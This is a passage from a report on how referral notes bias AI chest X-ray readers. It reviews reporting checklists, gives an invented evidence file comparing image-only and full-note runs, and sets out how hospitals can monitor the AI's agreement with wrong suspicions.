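Free text does not by itself prevent clearance. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a conversational product in which, according to Innolitics, a fixed protocol makes the decisions. An image reader could use a similar design, in which a language model extracts the site of pain or a past operation from the note and passes only those fields to the model that reads the image.

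### What reporting standards ask about the note

Journals use checklists to make authors describe their studies properly. STARD 2015, the main checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, includes an item on whether clinical information was available to the people who read the test and to those who set the reference standard. Its AI version, STARD-AI (2025), adds items about the AI and its data. An author can satisfy the item on clinical information by writing "yes", which would be equally true of Sarwar's drawings of sore feet and of the false histories that Zhianpour and Janghorbani invented.

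CLAIM, a medical imaging AI checklist updated in 2024, includes items on the model's inputs and outputs and the source of the reference standard. An author who follows it should disclose that the model received the indication, but no item specifically covers whether the indication was correct. DECIDE-AI (2022), which is for early trials in real clinics, covers how staff acquired and entered the input data, how the output reached users, and how often users agreed with the AI. These items come closest to tracing a suspicion from the referrer to the signed report.

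QUADAS is a tool for judging the quality of published accuracy studies. The original 2003 version included a question on whether readers had the same clinical data as they would in practice. The 2011 revision, QUADAS-2, has no separate question on this, so reviewers have to consider it when they judge whether a study applies to their own review. QUADAS-2 does include a question on whether the reference standard was set without knowledge of the test's result. A study that takes its labels from radiologists' reports could pass on that point even though the referral note had influenced both the radiologist and the AI. Reviewers may add their own questions to QUADAS-2, and for these systems they should add one on whether anyone who set the reference standard had read the note.

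Authors can report what text the model and the readers received, when they received it, whether it came from real requests, and how often it pointed to the correct reading.

### An evidence file for one product

Suppose a company sells software that drafts chest X-ray reports. The software reads each image twice in separate runs, once without any text and once with the full referral note. All the entries in this file are invented:

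| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared text inputs | The image-only run receives no text. The full-note run receives age, sex and the note as stored in the radiology system. Neither run receives earlier reports. |
| Misleading notes | Readers who had not seen the notes set the answers for 600 X-rays. The image-only run got 540 right. Misleading notes made 38 of those wrong (7%), and 27 of the 38 errors named the suggested disease. They corrected two of the 60 wrong answers. |
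| Supporting notes | These corrected 30 of the 60 wrong answers and made five of the 540 correct ones wrong. |
| Reader study, misleading notes | Radiologists were wrong in 10% of readings with the image-only draft, and 11% when they also saw the full-note reading. |
| Reader study, supporting notes | Radiologists were wrong in 8% of readings with the image-only draft, and 5% when they also saw the full-note reading. |
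| Warning to users | "The second reading used the referral note. If it agrees with the suspected diagnosis, do not count this as independent evidence." |
| Changes | The company repeats the note tests after any change to the model or its instructions. The hospital requests a repeat if it redesigns its order form. |
| Monitoring | Every quarter, the hospital checks 200 suspicions that later proved wrong. If the note led the software to repeat 18 or more of them, the hospital starts a review. |

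The hospital should use the file to decide which run produces the draft. In the note tests, supporting notes produced a net gain of 25 correct readings and misleading notes a net loss of 36, so the full-note run beats the image-only run if more than 59% of notes are right (36 ÷ 61). The hospital checks its past requests and finds that only 40% of the diseases named in them were later confirmed. It therefore uses the image-only run for the draft and shows the full-note reading beside it.

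The reader study gives some support for showing the second reading. With 40% of suspicions correct, the hospital would expect a gain of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points and a loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, a net reduction of six wrong reports per 1,000 patients. This benefit is small and uncertain. If the 95% interval for the one-point loss runs from −1 to 3 points, a loss at the upper end would mean six more wrong reports per 1,000 patients rather than six fewer.

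The company should not rely on the warning, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that telling radiologists about an AI's limits may change little. The EU's device rules also require a manufacturer to reduce a risk first through safe design, then through protective measures, and only then by informing users. Running the image-only pass separately is a design measure, so it should count for more than any wording on the screen.

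### Monitoring agreement with the note

Regulators haven't settled how to monitor such a product. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring AI devices' real-world performance, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring was still pending in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

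The obvious measure is how often the AI agrees with the referrer's suspicion, but this can hide a serious change. Here are invented results from the full-note run for 1,000 patients in winter, and for another 1,000 in summer after a software update:

| | Winter | Summer, after the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed with a suspicion later confirmed | 340 of 400 (85%) | 272 of 320 (85%) |
| AI agreed with a suspicion later refuted | 60 of 600 (10%) | 128 of 680 (19%) |
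| AI agreed with the suspicion overall | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Overall agreement is the same in both seasons, but the AI repeated wrong suspicions almost twice as often after the update, while fewer patients had the suspected disease. Reviewers can detect this problem only by checking the later diagnoses.

Some of those wrong agreements would have happened without the note, because the image-only run also makes mistakes. The hospital should therefore consider only patients whose suspected disease was later ruled out and whose image-only reading did not name it, and measure the share for whom the full-note run did name it. In the company's test, the full-note run named the disease for 27 of the 540 X-rays that the image-only run had read correctly, or 5%.

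At that 5% rate, the hospital would expect 10 cases in a quarterly sample of 200. Chance alone would produce 18 or more in about 1.2% of quarters, or roughly once in 20 years. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have a 72% chance of reaching the 18-case trigger in the first quarter and a 92% chance of reaching it within two quarters. Finding 200 eligible patients would take about 350 follow-ups if 60% of suspicions are wrong and the image-only run independently repeats 5% of those.

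The 5% baseline comes from notes written for a test, so it may not suit real referral notes. The hospital could set its own baseline during a few months of shadow deployment. It should also set a fixed upper limit, because if the product defers too often from the first day, the hospital's baseline will be too high to reveal the problem.

As with test labels, the later diagnosis must not depend on the report. If a patient with a virus is wrongly reported to have pneumonia, takes antibiotics and recovers, the discharge record will also list pneumonia, and the AI's error will count as a success. Reviewers should instead base the diagnosis on later scans, laboratory results and the course of the illness, without seeing the AI's readings, the original report or the referrer's suspicion. They should choose patients at random, because those who get a later CT scan are usually sicker or have more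 puzzling X-rays. They should count patients whose diagnosis stays unclear separately.

The hospital can also track how often the two runs disagree, which requires no follow-up. A sudden rise after an update would be visible within days. The rise would justify a closer look but would not prove deference, because the software could be making better use of good notes.

When the quarterly error count reaches 18, the hospital should switch off the full-note run and keep the image-only draft. The company then repeats the original note tests on the current version. If the results have worsened, the update is the likely cause. If they haven't, the notes may have changed, perhaps because the hospital added a "concern for" prompt to its order form. Reviewers should also check how many of the 18 errors reached a signed report, since the radiologists may have caught most of them.

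An error that contributes to reaching the trigger might be a reportable incident, although reaching the trigger is not one in itself. EU law covers serious harm that a device causes indirectly, which could include a missed cancer, and normally gives the manufacturer at most 15 days to report it. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a missed lung nodule may not become apparent for a year or more. The hospital should therefore keep both readings, the exact note and the model's version for several years.
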